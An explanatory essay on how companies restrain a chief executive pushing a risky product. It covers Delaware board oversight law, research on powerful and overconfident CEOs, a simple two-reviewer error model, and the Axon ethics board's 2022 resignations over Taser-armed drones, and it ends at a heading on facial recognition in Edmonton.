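# How companies restrain a chief executive who is set on a risky product: outside councils, boards and dependence on one leader

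## Who decides whether a product launches, and who can stop it

Corporate governance is the system of offices, votes and rules through which people run a company and hold its managers to account. One of its harder problems arises when a chief executive, often the company's founder, wants to sell something that the company's own experts believe will hurt people. The experts may be wrong, and founders have pushed through good products that everyone around them disliked. Someone has to make the final decision, and companies have tried to keep that from always being the same person by using outside ethics councils, committees of directors, formal vetoes and trusts that choose directors. Axon (which makes Taser stun guns), Meta, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up at least one of these.

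### From shareholders to the chief executive

Shareholders in an American company elect a board of directors, who are legally responsible for the company. The directors appoint the chief executive, supervise that person and can dismiss them. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, and the holders of a majority of the votes can remove directors, ordinarily without giving a reason. Shareholders do not run the business, according to the open legal casebook H2O, and they do not vote on products.

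Directors do not usually vote on products either. *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), the leading court opinion on directors' supervision, states that the law requires a board itself to authorize only the most significant acts: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. A new product is seldom any of these, so the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has picked, decides whether to launch it unless a rule gives that decision to someone else. OpenAI's written safety policy follows this pattern. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an internal group assesses the risks of a new AI model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated alternate then decides whether to release it.

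How long a rule lasts depends partly on where it is written. A chief executive can usually rewrite an internal policy, and a board can repeal its own resolution. The certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state, is harder to change because shareholders must normally vote on the change too. In Delaware, a company can use its certificate to give some of the board's powers to other people.

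### Four powers

Anyone who might restrain a chief executive has one or more of four powers. The weakest is the power to be informed, as when a bank's directors receive a quarterly report on loans that customers have stopped repaying. The second is the power to object or delay. A company lawyer, for example, can ask the marketing department to hold an advertisement for a week while she checks its claims, but the head of marketing can run it anyway. The third is the power to block, which makes a refusal final. At a drug factory, a batch stays in the warehouse until the quality manager signs off on it. The strongest is the power to dismiss, which a board uses when it replaces a chief executive after two years of losses.

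Each power is of little use without the weaker ones. A board cannot block a launch it learns about only afterward, and it cannot block one sensibly unless it can raise objections and delay the launch until it has heard the answers. Directors who dismiss a chief executive need reasons that staff and investors will accept, and overriding a block is a strong one. A board that can only dismiss must either let the product launch or lose the company's leader. A veto also depends on the power to dismiss, because a chief executive who can ignore it and keep the job can treat it as an objection.

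Boards often lack the information they need to intervene, because they learn most of what they know from the executives they supervise. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them. Nobody could run a large company without such reliance, but it gives executives some room to leave out an inconvenient report. Allen called relevant and timely information "an essential predicate" for a board's supervision.

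Companies give the four powers to different bodies. An advisory council is a group of experts that may state a view on a decision but cannot block it, and an outside council may know only what the company chooses to tell it. A board committee can have more legal authority, because Delaware lets directors delegate nearly all of their powers to it. The main exceptions are changing the bylaws and approving matters on which shareholders must vote. A release veto is the formal power to stop a product from launching, and a company can give one to a committee, an officer or an outside body. The holder may not use it, however. Stokel-Walker likewise distinguishes between having a legal right to intervene at an AI company and actually intervening.

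### Votes and independence

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but shareholders can replace the board's directors. Normally each share carries one vote. With dual-class shares, some shares carry more votes than others, so a founder can control a company without owning most of it. For example, a founder who holds a tenth of the shares, at ten votes each, outvotes everyone else combined if the other shares carry one vote each. A controlling founder has enough votes, alone or with co-founders, to decide shareholder elections. If the board dismisses such a founder, the founder can use those votes to replace the board, either immediately or at the next election.

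Stock exchanges classify a company as controlled when one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, and they exempt it from the usual rule that most directors be independent. Delaware applies a broader test of control to deals in which a large shareholder has a personal interest. A holder of one third of the votes can count as controlling if that person also has managerial authority and, in effect, the power of a majority holder. Some founders who run their own companies fit this description.

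A company can protect some directors from a founder's votes. Its certificate of incorporation may let one class of stockholders elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. A company can use this to create a mission guardian, a person or body with the power to protect the company's stated purpose, even against investors.

An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company or its managers. Such ties can be hard to judge. In a 2019 case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of W.J. Rankin, a retired executive. The chief executive's family had advanced Rankin's career, and a local fundraising campaign had put his name on a building, according to a case summary, Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. Rankin's independence mattered because the lower court had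 found the plaintiff one director short of showing that the board could not be impartial.

A recent amendment to Delaware law has since made such doubts harder to raise. Courts now presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a deal if the director is not a party to it and the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026) describes how a judge applied the presumption in June 2026 in a suit over a $50 million share grant to a founder.

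Courts still examine whether directors labeled independent act independently. In October 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, barred the internet company Cloudflare from a share restructuring meant to preserve its co-founders' voting control. Stockholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that a special committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. In November, Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported that the court had since cleared Cloudflare to seek an immediate review. Even a director who is legally independent can know too little about a product to argue with the person who built it.

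The directors of a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company's conduct affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations. This form gives directors legal room to turn down a profitable product, but it does not require them to turn down any particular one, and the people a product might harm get no vote.

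### The duty of oversight

Courts seldom punish directors for approving a bad product. Under the business judgment rule, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls the centerpiece of the state's corporate law, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with due care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. Allen, a judge, wrote that even a decision the court considers "stupid" or "irrational" is no ground for holding directors liable, so long as they followed a rational process or made a good-faith effort to serve the company.

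Under Delaware law, directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up ways of learning about serious risks and to act on warnings. It covers cases where directors decided nothing because they were not paying attention. Its modern form comes from Allen's 1996 opinion in a shareholder suit against the directors of Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Caremark had paid doctors who prescribed its products or sent it patients. According to one indictment, a single Minneapolis doctor received more than $1.1 million. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and had to pay about $250 million in all, which the shareholders sought to recover from the directors.

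The directors could point to a 1963 ruling that a board with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage". Allen read that ruling narrowly. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that brings them the information they need in time. He then approved a settlement that gave Caremark some new compliance procedures and no money, because its board had made that effort and the claims were extremely weak. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make directors liable. Allen defended this high bar by arguing that it makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards.

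In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)* quotes, the Delaware Supreme Court restated the test for holding directors liable for failures of oversight. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, they must have known they were not doing their duty. For a long time, no lawsuit under this test got past the first stage.

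*Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Blue Bell case, changed that. Listeria in the company's ice cream had caused three deaths and a recall of every product (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Reports of contamination had reached managers but not the board. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee and no regular procedure for receiving food-safety reports, and its minutes contained no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. The defendants answered that government inspectors visited the plants and that regulation was already extensive. The court rejected this argument, writing that nominal compliance did not imply "a system to monitor food safety at the board level" (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

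That ruling let the case continue but did not find anyone liable. The trial, the first on a claim of this kind, ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about how warnings reached them had surprised the court.

Plaintiffs seldom win. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders who sue must first show that the board could not fairly decide whether to bring it, usually because most directors face a real prospect of liability or lack independence. They must show this with specific facts, before they can question witnesses. Carelessness is not enough either, because Delaware companies may adopt a clause that frees directors from paying damages for it. No clause can excuse disloyalty, but the courts treat a failure of oversight as disloyal only when directors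 acted in bad faith, meaning that they knowingly neglected their duty. A complaint must therefore allege "fairly extreme facts" to survive, as Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) puts it.

In 2021 the judge Morgan Zurn allowed a shareholder suit over the 737 MAX to proceed against directors of the aircraft maker Boeing. The shareholders alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before a Lion Air jet crashed in October 2018, and that it then ignored warning signs until an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in March 2019, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). The parties settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra, *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*).

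After the crashes, Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee, among other reforms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). Shareholders sued again after a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in midair in January 2024. Zurn dismissed all the oversight claims on August 13, 2026, as Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley report. The plaintiffs had argued, among other things, that the board kept its production targets while knowing of general safety risks. Zurn found this insufficient to overcome the presumption of good faith and noted that the plaintiffs had not alleged that the targets broke the law, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026).

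The contrast arises because a judge has to find that directors knew of a danger and did nothing. A judge can infer this from evidence of an ignored warning, such as a dated report and a later meeting at which nobody raised it. Directors who heard the warning, discussed it and went ahead have made a business decision, which the courts leave alone. Other recent rulings fit this pattern. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let claims proceed against former directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent over their oversight of compliance with drug regulation (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). The same court rejected an attempt to turn failed investments at B. Riley Financial into oversight claims. Sultanian reads that ruling as a bar on attacks made in hindsight (*Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, 2026).

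How these rules apply to AI is still uncertain. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Under existing case law, directors faced with a risky but lawful product must make a real effort to learn about the danger, and are then almost free to accept it.

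A board can keep the chief executive who proposed the product, and it may feel it has little choice. Key-person risk is the harm a company would suffer if one person left, became unable to work or had to be removed. The greater that harm, the less credible the board's threat to dismiss the chief executive.

To learn whether anyone could have stopped a given launch, one has to study the dispute itself as well as the company's certificate and bylaws. That means finding out who knew about the product and its dangers, who objected, who had the power to refuse, who could have dismissed the person in charge, and what happened next.

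## What research says about relying on one leader's judgement

Letting someone besides the chief executive stop a launch helps if that person catches enough bad products to make up for the good ones they block. That depends on how often each of the two is wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same products. Economists have a simple model of this problem. Finance researchers have also compared companies whose leaders differ in power or confidence, though nearly all of these studies looked at profits and share prices.

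### One decider or two

In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz published a model of how organizations choose projects when the people deciding are neither greedy nor lazy but sometimes misjudge projects. Each project is either good or bad. Nobody can see which, but people are more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. In what Sah and Stiglitz called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two people approve it, one after the other, while in a polyarchy either person can start a project alone.

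Suppose a company has 100 product proposals, 80 good and 20 harmful. If the chief executive decides alone and approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the harmful ones, the company launches 72 good products and 6 harmful ones.

The company then adds a reviewer who has the same error rates and must also approve each launch. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the chief executive's, the reviewer passes 90% of the 72 good products and 30% of the 6 harmful ones. That leaves 64.8 good launches and 1.8 harmful ones. The company has cut harmful launches by more than two thirds and lost about seven good products.

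If the reviewer copies the chief executive's verdict half the time, the second review prevents only half as much harm as before, even though two people still sign off on every launch. The reviewer then passes 95% of the good products that reach review and 65% of the harmful ones, so 68.4 good and 3.9 harmful products reach customers.

An adviser without a veto has even less effect. An independent adviser would object to 7.2 of the chief executive's 72 good products and 4.2 of the 6 harmful ones. If the chief executive overrules 80% of these objections, 70.6 good products and 5.2 harmful ones go ahead, close to the 72 and 6 that would go ahead with no adviser.

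| Who decides | Good products launched | Harmful products launched | Harmful share of launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Independent reviewer must also agree | 64.8 | 1.8 | 2.7% |
| Reviewer must agree but copies half the time | 68.4 | 3.9 | 5.4% |
| Independent adviser, overruled in 80% of disagreements | 70.6 | 5.2 | 6.8% |

Any review blocks some good products. Here the independent reviewer blocks 7.2 good products to stop 4.2 harmful ones, so the company should want this reviewer only if the average harmful product does at least 1.7 times as much damage as the average good one does good. That is doubtful for phone cases and very likely for heart drugs. The ratio is the same for the reviewer who copies and the adviser who is usually overruled, because both block fewer good and harmful products in the same proportion. The company can therefore improve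 the ratio by finding a reviewer who makes fewer mistakes, but not by weakening the one it has.

Independent judgement is hard to achieve. Even an honest reviewer with no ties to the chief executive will tend to share the product team's mistakes if that team is their only source of information. Groups can also talk themselves into a shared error. Psychologists have documented "groupthink" and other situations in which people take more risk when deciding together than they would separately.

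Competing companies form a polyarchy. If two rivals consider the same 100 proposals and each launches whatever its chief executive approves, between them they launch 79.2 of the good products and 10.2 of the harmful ones. A company that turns down a harmful product protects the public less if a competitor is free to sell it.

### Powerful chief executives and extreme results

Sah and Stiglitz's theory implies that a company's results should vary less when more people share its decisions, because a very good or very bad idea has to get past all of them. It makes no clear prediction about average results. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tested the idea in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), using data from 1992 to 1999 on 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, excluding banks and utilities.

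The researchers looked for three signs that a chief executive had power over colleagues. In 9% of the company-years, the chief executive was also a founder. In 29%, no other top executive sat on the board. In 41%, the chief executive was also chairman, and either held the title of president too or ran a company with no president or chief operating officer. The researchers then tested whether companies with these features had more variable results, after allowing for factors such as industry, size, age, debt and the chief executive's shareholding.

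Founders made the clearest difference, with monthly stock returns about 22% more volatile at companies they ran. Being the only executive on the board had a smaller effect, and holding several titles had no reliable effect on stock returns. Adams and colleagues also combined the three signs of power into an index and compared the top and bottom fifths of companies. The companies with powerful leaders had both the best and the worst stock returns.

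The researchers found no evidence that these companies did worse on average. Founder-led companies earned about 1.7 percentage points more on their assets, and investors valued them more highly. But the sample consists of companies that were large in 1998, so it would not include a founder-led company that collapsed in 1995. The researchers point out that such gaps should make the difference in volatility look smaller than it is. The gaps could also make founders' average performance look better than it was.

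Volatility might also lead to power, for instance if a company in trouble hands control to one person. To check this, Adams and colleagues used the number of founders a company had and whether they had died before 1992. Both affect whether a founder is in charge but probably have little to do with volatility today. With this method, the estimated effect of having a founder as chief executive grew about fourfold. Companies whose founders have died also tend to be old and settled, which makes the test somewhat less reliable, although the researchers controlled for age.

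The chief executive's power had almost no effect on the volatility of company results in industries where managers have little room for choice, such as petroleum, but a clear effect where they have a lot. Industries that make new consumer products or AI models probably fall in the second group. The researchers also found that results were no more variable at companies where the chief executive helped choose the directors. They suggest this may be because outside directors rely on the chief executive for information, so it matters more whether other senior managers can argue back.

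Chief executives in general may matter less than these results suggest. Board Agenda (2021) reports that the researchers Bris and Zargari attributed only about 2% of the variability in stock returns to chief executives. The two findings are compatible, because most chief executives inherit a business and run it much as someone else would, and an average over all of them can obscure the effect of a few founders who make choices nobody else would have made.

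### Overconfident chief executives

A powerful leader with good judgement may need little restraint, so researchers in a second group of studies tried to identify leaders whose judgement is skewed. The best known of these studies are by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate. Their 2004 paper, *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, assumes a chief executive who wants to serve shareholders but overestimates what the company's projects will earn.

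In their model, ignoring interest, a sensible manager keeps investing until the last dollar spent brings back exactly one dollar. An overconfident manager overestimates returns by a fraction Δ, and so keeps investing until the last dollar actually brings back 1/(1 + Δ) dollars, or 80 cents if Δ is 25%. The same manager thinks investors undervalue the company and so dislikes selling them new shares. Such a company would therefore spend too freely when it has cash and cut back when it would have to raise money from outsiders.

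Malmendier and Tate identified overconfident chief executives by how they handled their own stock options and shares. Companies often pay chief executives in options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price for up to ten years. Once the shares are worth well above that price, a cautious executive cashes in the options, because their job and much of their wealth already depend on the company. One who keeps them is betting that the shares will keep rising. The researchers used three separate measures of overconfidence on data from 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994: holding an option into its final year, repeatedly keeping options when the shares had risen more than 67% above the fixed price, and continuing to buy extra company stock.

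Companies run by the executives who kept options past the 67% mark invested about 23 cents more of each additional dollar of cash flow than companies run by their peers. With the final-year measure, the effect was strongest among companies that depended most on selling new shares, as the model predicts. However, some of the final-year estimates are no longer reliable once the statistics account for the fact that several years of data from one company are not independent. The three measures also give different rates of overconfidence. The final-year measure flagged 85 of 661 executives and the stock-buying measure flagged 97 of 158, although the executives in the second group were all long-serving.

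Inside knowledge that the shares are undervalued does not explain well why executives hold on to options, because holding should then pay off, and on average it did not. Executives who kept options past the 67% mark did better than they would have by cashing in and buying an index fund only about 46% of the time. A taste for risk does not explain the pattern well either, since executives who like risk should be more willing to borrow, which would make their investment depend less on cash flow.

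Acquisitions test more directly whether these leaders make bad decisions. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), Malmendier and Tate studied 394 large companies over the same years. Executives who had held an option into its final year, with the shares at least 40% above the fixed price, made an acquisition in about 16% of years, compared with 11% for the others. Their odds of making one were 1.65 times as high. The difference was largest for purchases outside the company's own industry.

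In the three days around a bid, the buyer's shares lost 0.90% on average if the chief executive was overconfident by this measure and 0.12% if not. Overconfident executives made up under 11% of the sample but accounted for 44% of the value that buyers' shareholders lost around bids. These figures reflect what investors expected at the time, which may differ from how the deals turned out.

As a check, Malmendier and Tate counted how often business newspapers had described each chief executive as "confident" or "optimistic" and how often as "cautious," "frugal" or similar. The odds of later making a first acquisition were 1.8 times as high for those the press portrayed as more confident as for the rest. Because this measure doesn't depend on stock options, it is harder to attribute the whole result to taxes or pay.

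What the option measure captures is less certain. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, obtained personality assessments that a consulting firm had made of more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs. Sixty-seven of the candidates later ran public companies, and the option measure flagged nine of these. The nine scored lower than the others on general ability, and also on listening and openness to criticism. So some of what looks like overconfidence may be plain lack of skill, although nine people is a very small group. Even after controlling for ability, the researchers still found a link between the option measure and how companies invest, according to the abstract of *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*

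Overconfidence does not seem to be bad for companies overall. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2025), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, pooled earlier studies and found that companies with overconfident leaders perform somewhat better. An earlier pooled analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Understanding the Effects of CEO Overconfidence* (2018), also found a positive link, but its strength depended on how much discretion managers had. Kowalzick, Ahrens and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits*, still call the evidence inconclusive and argue that overconfidence can help or hinder the rescue of a failing company. A leader can overpay for acquisitions and still do well by trying things a more realistic person would never start. Malmendier and Tate acknowledge that overconfidence can offset excessive caution and attract employees who share the leader's outlook.

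Malmendier and Tate's advice to boards concerns leaders who mean well. Shares and options are meant to make executives act in shareholders' interest, but overconfident executives think they already do, so granting more will not change their minds. The need to raise outside money does restrain them. Malmendier and Tate also suggest that independent directors take a more active part in assessing and choosing projects, which few boards do for products.

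Suppose the chief executive in the worked example is overconfident and approves 95% of good proposals and 60% of harmful ones. Working alone, they would launch 76 good products and 12 harmful ones. The same independent reviewer as before would stop 8.4 of the harmful products but also 7.6 of the good ones, a much better trade-off than with the more careful chief executive. But an overconfident leader is also likely to overrule an adviser more often, so advice alone is a poor safeguard at the companies that would gain most from review.

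### The case for a strong founder

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made the fullest argument for leaving founders in control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). Founders often give up money to keep control, for example by selling fewer shares than they could. A common explanation is that control lets them take private benefits at other shareholders' expense, such as inflated pay or jobs for relatives. Goshen and Hamdani think many founders have a better reason to want control, because they believe in a plan whose value they cannot prove to anyone else. They call this belief the founder's idiosyncratic vision.

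A founder might spend six years and most of a company's money on a new kind of battery while investors see only losses. The investors can't tell whether the founder is patient or stubborn, and if they had the votes, they might reasonably shut the project down a year before it worked. A founder who fears this may choose a safer project instead. A founder with secure control can finish the battery, and if it sells, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares. Goshen and Hamdani conclude that courts should leave business decisions to controlling shareholders but intervene when those shareholders use the company to enrich themselves. Anthropic has given its own reasons for leaving votes with its founders.

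This argument exposes a weakness in the worked example, which counts every good product as equally good. Reviewers probably approve a sound but familiar product more readily than a strange one, so the seven good products they block may include the best of the 80. Consistent with this concern, Adams and colleagues found that the powerful chief executives in their data produced the highest returns as well as the lowest. They warn that spreading power more widely makes spectacular success less likely.

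A vision can also become outdated, and a founder with secure votes can stay long after it has. Research on companies with dual-class shares suggests that this happens. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared such companies with similar ones that have a single class of shares. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly when they first sold shares to the public, but this premium faded over the following years. The early premium may reflect the founders more than the share structure, because investors accept weak voting rights most readily from founders they already admire. That admiration less easily explains the later decline.

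Partly for this reason, the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel have argued against letting founders keep extra votes forever. They favor a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a fixed number of years unless the other shareholders agree to extend them. A founder would still be free to build the battery, and investors would have a say over what comes after it. A sunset clause does little about a harmful product launched in the early years, while the founder still has the extra votes.

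### Harm that share prices miss

All of this research measures success for shareholders, so when Adams and colleagues find that powerful leaders do no worse on average, they mean no worse for investors. A product that earns a company $100 million and causes injuries that cost the public $300 million counts as a success in these data, unless lawsuits, regulators or angry customers make the company bear enough of that cost.

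Unlike other people, investors also have a reason to like variable results. Someone who owns shares in 300 companies can accept many failures in exchange for a few enormous successes, because the gains can offset the losses. A person injured by one company's product gets nothing from another company's success. Goshen and Hamdani's argument has a similar limit. Investors who buy shares with few votes have agreed to trust the founder, usually at a price that reflects the risk, but the product's users and bystanders have not agreed to this.

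In these studies, an overconfident chief executive is one who overestimates the company's future share price. How well chief executives forecast sales or price acquisitions doesn't necessarily show how much they care about safety. It seems plausible that someone who dismisses warnings about a merger would also dismiss warnings about a product. The low scores for openness to criticism suggest this, but none of these researchers tested it.

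Sah and Stiglitz's model is easier to apply to public harm, because "bad" can mean bad for anyone. But it assumes that the chief executive and the reviewer would agree about a product if they both saw it clearly. In a real dispute, they may agree on what the product will do but disagree about whether that is acceptable, and a second review of the facts won't resolve that disagreement.

Nobody knows the true error rates either. The 90% and 30% in the example are invented, and companies give researchers little data to replace them. A harmful product that goes on sale can leave injured customers, news reports and court records, while a good product that a reviewer wrongly blocked usually leaves only a slide deck. Histories of famous launches therefore tend to understate the harm review does by blocking good products.

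## Axon: an outside ethics board votes against Taser drones

Axon, an Arizona company, makes Taser stun guns and is the main American supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up a board of outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI products for the police. In 2022 the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Less than three weeks later Rick Smith, Axon's co-founder and chief executive, announced that the company would develop such drones for schools, and nine of the board's twelve members resigned. Both sides published their reasons, so outsiders can follow this dispute more closely than most.

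### The board's early influence

The board was an advisory council. Axon wanted it to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products," according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). At their first meeting, the members wrote operating principles as commitments from Axon, including one to involve the board as early as possible in new products. Axon's engineers answered the members' detailed questions, and Smith regularly attended meetings.

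Some critics doubted this would be enough. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined. An open letter to the new board, posted on the website of the digital-rights group EFF (2018), urged members to recommend against any product whose unethical uses Axon could not effectively limit.

For several years Axon took much of the board's advice. In 2019 the members concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it. Axon later adopted nearly all of their recommendations on Fleet 3, a police-car camera system that reads license plates, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work in 2020 EOY report*. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. It rejected other advice, but the members thought they had enough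 influence to stay.

### A vote on a police pilot

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the year of work that followed. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University who had chaired the board, wrote the report with staff of the university's Policing Project and the eight board members who resigned with him.

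A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might let them stay at a distance and spare the person's life. The board considered this the best case for the product and, with Axon's agreement, reviewed only this use. Several members thought other uses, such as controlling crowds at protests, were not worth considering further.

The members designed the safest pilot they could and then voted on whether Axon should run it, rather than debating armed drones in general. Their design required a person to make every decision to fire, and the weapon stayed locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was within the rules. Police departments needed permission from legislators and had to publish video of each use. Axon had to be able to disable the weapon if a department misused it.

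In May 2022 the ethics board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*. The four members in favor pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year. They thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk if it might reduce that number substantially.

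The other eight also took this benefit seriously and accepted that Axon was willing to adopt safeguards, but they doubted that police would obey the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers sued for misconduct seldom pay anything themselves. Axon could choose a well-run department for the pilot, but if the pilot succeeded, Axon might sell the drones to many others. It had little control over whom its customers hired. In a typical year, Florida police agencies employ about 1,100 officers whom another agency previously fired. Some members also feared that competitors would copy the product without its safeguards.

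At the board's request, Axon paid for a review of studies on whether Tasers lead police to use more force, but the research could not settle the question. Only three of the studies provided any evidence about cause and effect. In Chicago, total use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and they did not use their guns any less, although use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but more aggressive officers may have been the first to sign up for Tasers. In a Las Vegas study, officers used Tasers in place of stronger force, but this was a training exercise in which they were in no danger.

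The majority may therefore have been wrong. If Taser drones would have replaced many police shootings, people could have died because the majority advised against even a small trial. All twelve members called the decision difficult.

### Smith's announcement

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon (2022) announced that it had formally begun developing a remotely operated Taser drone as part of a plan to stop mass shootings. The drones would wait in schools and other buildings, perhaps in the ceiling. Camera networks would help a human operator find a gunman and stun him within 60 seconds. Axon promised a working demonstration in 2023 and a full system in 2024, according to its press release, reproduced by UAS Vision. Members of Axon's outside ethics board had discussed school shootings briefly but had never evaluated using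 the drones to stop them.

Smith had wanted such a drone for years and described one in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. He argued that the only workable answer to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that a drone would be safer. He also noted that buildings had sprinklers for fires but nothing similar for gunfire, although fires killed 3,500 people in the United States in 2020 and firearms killed 45,222. In an interview with the Associated Press, he denied that he was exploiting a tragedy and said the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

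In the same press release, Axon disclosed that most members of the ethics board had voted against the earlier proposal. It asked them to reconsider because of the shootings.

Board members objected first to the timing. Axon told them of the plan shortly before announcing it, and before they had explained their vote to the company. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as the operating principles required. He saw no reason to hurry, since Axon did not expect to have anything ready for a couple of years.

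Many members also thought the drones would not work. Mass shooters often wear body armor, which can stop a Taser, and a drone cannot open a classroom door. Axon later suggested cutting an opening in every door. The plan also depended on live camera surveillance, which the board had warned against for years.

Smith paused the project on Sunday, June 5, "in light of feedback." By then, board member Wael Abd-Almageed had already told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning, according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work as some on ethics panel said to resign* (2022). The nine published their reasons on Monday in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only," but had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. They put the board's size at twelve members, though some accounts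 give eleven or thirteen.

### What stopped the plan

The vote alone did not stop Smith, who knew the result when he announced the drones. The effects of the resignations and the public criticism are harder to separate because both came within four days of the announcement. Gizmodo attributed the pause to a backlash from the public, civil liberties groups and privacy advocates as well as the board. EFF had urged people to challenge Smith during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. The former board members later wrote that Axon had paused because of the resignations. Smith mentioned only feedback in general and admitted that his enthusiasm had led the company to move too quickly.

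Nine well-known experts leaving at once was news, and without that publicity their resignations would probably have put little pressure on Axon. The vote also helped indirectly, because the members could show that they had formally rejected a much more limited version of what Smith was now proposing.

Axon's directors could have stopped the project or dismissed Smith. He has no extra votes to protect him, since each share carries one vote, and the board of directors is mostly independent and has an independent chair (Axon, 2026). In their report, the former ethics board members describe dealings with Smith and his staff but no appeal to the directors.

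One shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, later proposed ending work on the drones. Axon opposed the proposal, estimating that police could have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. Axon did not share the analysis behind that figure when The Markup asked for it.

Resignation was the strongest sanction the members had, and they could use it only once. Resigning damaged Axon's reputation, but the members also lost their early view of the company's products and their chance to change them. The rest of the board soon disbanded, which left Axon free to design a replacement. A mass resignation hurts a company most when the advisers are well known and the product is already in the news. Axon also gave up little by pausing the project, because it had no Taser drone to sell.

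### The new council and the return to drones

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its members are American and British community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics, and they review a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it. The Markup also found that Axon had apparently removed the old board's reports from its website.

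Axon kept working toward armed drones. In April 2023 it described Taser-like weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September a spokesperson told The Markup that Axon was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale, and that interest was highest where the drones could save the lives of officers and the public. That use is closer to what the ethics board had studied than to Smith's plan for schools.

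Axon has since built a large business in defending against drones. It acquired the counter-drone company Dedrone in 2024, and Dedrone's quarterly revenue had passed $100 million by August 2026, according to Critical Communications Review (2026).

### Facial recognition in Edmonton

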